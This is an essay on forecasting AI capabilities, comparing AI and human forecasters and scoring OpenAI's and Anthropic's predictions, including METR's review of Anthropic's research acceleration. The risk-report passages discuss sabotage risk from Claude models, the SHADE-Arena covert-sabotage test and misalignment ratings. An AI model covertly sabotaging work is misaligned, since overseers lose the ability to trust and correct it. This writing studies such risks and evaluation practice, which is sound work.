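A panel of experts takes weeks to assemble, and a developer may need a forecast for every new model. AI systems can produce a forecast in minutes, and on ordinary questions they now do nearly as well as people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The comparison is weaker than it would be with current human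 forecasts, because the superforecasters last answered in 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and bots forecast at the same time. In its summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. Professionals also took the top four individual places. Their lead over the bots had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In an August contest on the site that was open to the public, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had thought a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete.

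These contests are better evidence than older claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Those claims relied on questions that had already resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026* treats them as unreliable because information about the answers can leak into the test. But most of the contests' questions resolve within months, while a developer planning safeguards often has to look a year or more ahead. Metaculus's spring round, for example, ran from January to April and covered events due to be settled by May.

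AI systems do much worse at predicting science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models on advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the correct explanation of how an advance would work from four options 79.2% of the time. But no leading model scored above 52.6% when asked whether an advance would happen at all, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Forecasting a checkpoint usually involves the second kind of question.

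AI forecasters also share human forecasters' blind spot about AI, so averaging the two groups' forecasts won't remove the errors they have in common. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement. They are now testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, because they can replay it from the same position with one thing changed and see directly what that change caused.

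Abaluck's proposal, in which AI forecasters with inside access would trigger regulation, depends on conditional questions about future AI models, which have both of these weaknesses. Inside access might well help with the second, since an AI forecaster that can see the training plan doesn't have to guess whether the old trend will continue. A developer could test this with little effort by giving one system its plans and another only public information, then comparing their forecasts of the next model's scores.

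## Whether developers' own predictions have been scored

A developer's staff know the training plan, the results of the small runs and the scores of unreleased models, so they should be able to forecast their next model better than outsiders can. The public record is too thin to show whether they do. Developers have only occasionally published numerical forecasts of a frontier model next to the results. OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's loss and coding scores were close, and Meta's forecast of its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), was only slightly too low. Later predictions usually lack a probability or a clear test, and some have never left the company:

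| Class | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Given as a number and scored by the developer | OpenAI on GPT-4's loss and coding, 2023 | Close |
| | Meta on Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score, 2024 | Slightly too low |
| Scorable by outsiders, at least in part | OpenAI on "High" ability in biology, June 2025 | First model treated as High four weeks later |
| | OpenAI on "High" ability in cybersecurity, December 2025 | First model treated as High eight weeks later |
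| | Anthropic on which later models its February 2026 safety argument would cover | One condition probably failed by April |
| Too vague to score | OpenAI on an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal |
| | OpenAI on an automated researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |
| | Anthropic on "powerful AI" by early 2027 | Not yet due |
| | Anthropic on the future models behind its November threshold finding | No models or dates named |
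| Never published | Anthropic on a future model's metrics | METR saw the forecasts, the public did not |

### OpenAI's warnings about its next models

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. It expected them to cross its High threshold soon and said it was investing more in safeguards. On June 18, it wrote in a separate notice that upcoming models would reach High in biology. On July 17, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in that area.

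This warning was useful because, around the start of the year, the median reader of AI Digest gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risks in 2025. The February statement gave nearly five months' notice, but the June notice gave only four weeks, which is too little time to build a serious safeguard from scratch.

The notice is hard to score because OpenAI both made the prediction and decided whether it came true. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. That was sensible, but it means OpenAI's caution confirmed the forecast as much as the model's ability did. The notice also had no deadline, so the prediction would have been just as correct if the first High model had arrived in 2027.

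OpenAI made a weaker claim in its cybersecurity notice of December 10, 2025, saying that it was planning as though each new model *could* reach High. GPT-5.2, released the next day, and GPT-5.2-Codex, released a week after that, did not reach it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. All three results are consistent with "could". If OpenAI had instead given each release a 30% chance of reaching High, its average Brier score would have been 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

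The December notice was still more useful for deciding what to do than most forecasts. OpenAI committed to preparing for the worse case at every release, so staff didn't have to argue about whether 30% was high enough to act on.

### The research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail". In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal.

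A goal differs from a forecast because managers often set targets that they think they will probably miss. The larger problem is that "intern" could mean a model that runs an experiment somebody else has designed, or one that works for a week on a loosely described problem and produces something worth reading. OpenAI set no pass mark when it announced the goal, so it also decided what would count as reaching it and then announced the result. Its agents may well do everything a good intern does, but an outsider who doubted this in 2025 had no agreed test that could prove them wrong.

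OpenAI still has more than a year to fix this for the 2028 goal. It could publish a description of the research tasks, how long they take a skilled person, what share the system must complete without help, and who will judge the work. It should also state a probability, because governments and rivals should plan differently if the company thinks it has a 40% chance of meeting the goal than if it thinks the chance is 90%.

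Anthropic has a similar prediction outstanding, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the term might refer to a range of abilities, and that it isn't entirely clear whether the prediction is about the bottom or the middle of that range. Anthropic's published description, which it sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is demanding and includes working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research thinks the prediction should be held to that description. If people don't settle the definition before the deadline, they will probably argue about it afterwards.

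Some of Anthropic's other statements can't be scored. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists the stages of AI taking over the company's work, but gives the date of the last stage, in which models build and train their successors, only as "20XX?".

### What Anthropic's risk reports predict

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging important work is very low, and lists the conditions under which it expects the same argument to hold for later models. For example, it says that a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, would clearly be a reason for concern. Another condition is that progress stays gradual. A new model would fail to meet this condition if Anthropic trained it with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the previous model, or achieved pretraining gains equivalent to a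 fivefold increase in compute.

Anthropic had tried something similar in its pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also claimed that the report would apply to future models within a stated scope. This is good practice because the developer says beforehand which results would undermine its argument.

The condition about gradual progress probably failed within two months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). But only Anthropic can check whether the condition failed, because the exact test depends on training details that outsiders don't have.

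For a forecast in the same report, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether better tools had a more than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. All 16 said no. With a sample this small, up to about 17% of similar staff could have said yes. The question also leaves out most of what a developer needs to know, because someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% would both have answered no. A developer that would act at a 10% chance should ask each person for a probability.

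The three months ended in May, but Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether its forecast was right. To find out, it would have had to test Opus 4.6 again with the best tools available by then.

In February, Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year or so. METR later dated the start of a much faster period to October 2025. By February that period had lasted only four months and included few models, so Anthropic could easily have missed it.

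METR (2026) reviewed the report's treatment of automated research in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and warned that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. The warning about partial automation proved justified six months later, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold because of faster progress, without claiming that AI could replace its researchers.

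The August Risk Report revisited some of February's judgements. In it, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, and it downgraded a safety verdict from February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections. But the models had changed between the two reports, so the higher rating doesn't show that the February rating was wrong when Anthropic gave it.

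Mowshowitz notes that the August report's section on misalignment covers only present models and how their flaws might pass to later ones. He would have liked it to project future risks too.

Anthropic is more open about its deadlines for safety work. Its public log shows that on May 5, 2026, it moved the deadline for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the staff to work on another goal first. It had finished its jailbreak-finding system almost three months early. If Anthropic had given itself an 80% chance of meeting each deadline, its Brier scores would be 0.04 for the jailbreak-finding system and 0.64 for the Moonshot phase.

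### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The clearest evidence that developers make forecasts they don't publish comes from METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR saw "forecasts of a future model's metrics", according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark results, training compute, headcount and records of AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

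Developers may score their predictions privately, even though public scores are lacking. Anthropic forecasts at least some results, and a company that spends heavily on a training run has commercial reasons to compare the predicted loss with the actual one. It has less reason to score its predictions about dangerous abilities, because critics and regulators could use an embarrassing record. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind scores those predictions.

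METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it. These dates matter because, as Mowshowitz explains, public releases alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after.

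The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled also drew on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR could not describe.

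METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

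### Why METR thought the August report understated the pace

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

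METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the company might be to its own threshold, which readers trying to look ahead most needed to know. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold less than three months after publishing the report. Stating the probability of meeting it before the next report would have warned outsiders without revealing technical details.

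The later figures are hard to compare with the August one. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from Claude Opus 5.5's system card and about 1.7 from Haiku's, followed by METR's 1.9. These numbers may not all measure the same thing, and the set of models behind them changed. To track its own accuracy, Anthropic would have to pick one measure, forecast its next value and keep calculating it the same way.

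### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This matters for forecasting because progress could keep getting faster if AI advances speed up later ones, but not if the acceleration came from a one-off improvement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times the normal rate because 27 = 3³.

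Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. A company would then need 3² = 9 times as much labour to triple its rate of progress. She gives a range of four to nine times, and thinks the figure may now be around ten because the easiest ideas have already been found.

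In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. That is close to Cotra's figure, but Brinsa notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

In a comment posted after METR's assessment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer offers a different explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough, so the second may be the same improvement in training reaching Anthropic later. If AI had sped up the whole industry on top of the 2024 change, the frontier should by now be moving about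 four times as fast as before, but it is not moving that fast.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview to human research. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast in October 2026. As Cotra points out, METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against the alternative.

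Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so it can't be the cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that other inputs, such as hiring and compute for experiments, might have grown faster. One of the researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A forecast could help settle this. If Anthropic is only catching up, its index should keep rising at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If better models are making research faster, the rate could rise again in 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. A further rise in the rate would support METR's explanation. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because AI's growing help might only be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The forecast should also specify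 what happens if Anthropic delays a training run, as it has said it will.

### Checking forecasts without publishing them

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the details could help its rivals. That argument is strongest for estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which could show a rival where to focus, and much weaker for a record of how accurate the company's forecasts were.

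Suppose Anthropic gives a reviewer ten forecasts about its next model, each with an 80% interval. When the model is finished, the reviewer publishes only the number of results that fell inside their intervals. A rival would learn almost nothing from that number about how Anthropic trains its models. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the expected number is eight. If they are also independent, five or fewer will fall inside only about 3% of the time, so a result that low would be a reason to distrust the next set. But the results are likely to be correlated, so the reviewer would need forecasts for several models before judging the company harshly.

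The reviewer could also confirm when staff made each forecast, whether the company later changed the question, and whether it acted on the forecast as planned. Much of the necessary trust already exists. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic let METR and an internal review team read all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR has also seen forecasts of a future model, and could score them in a few days if Anthropic lets it return once that model exists.

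However, this would depend on the company's goodwill. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations. METR still needs companies to give it access, though, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A developer that wants people to trust its forecasts should therefore agree in writing, before anyone knows the results, that the reviewer may publish the score however bad it is.
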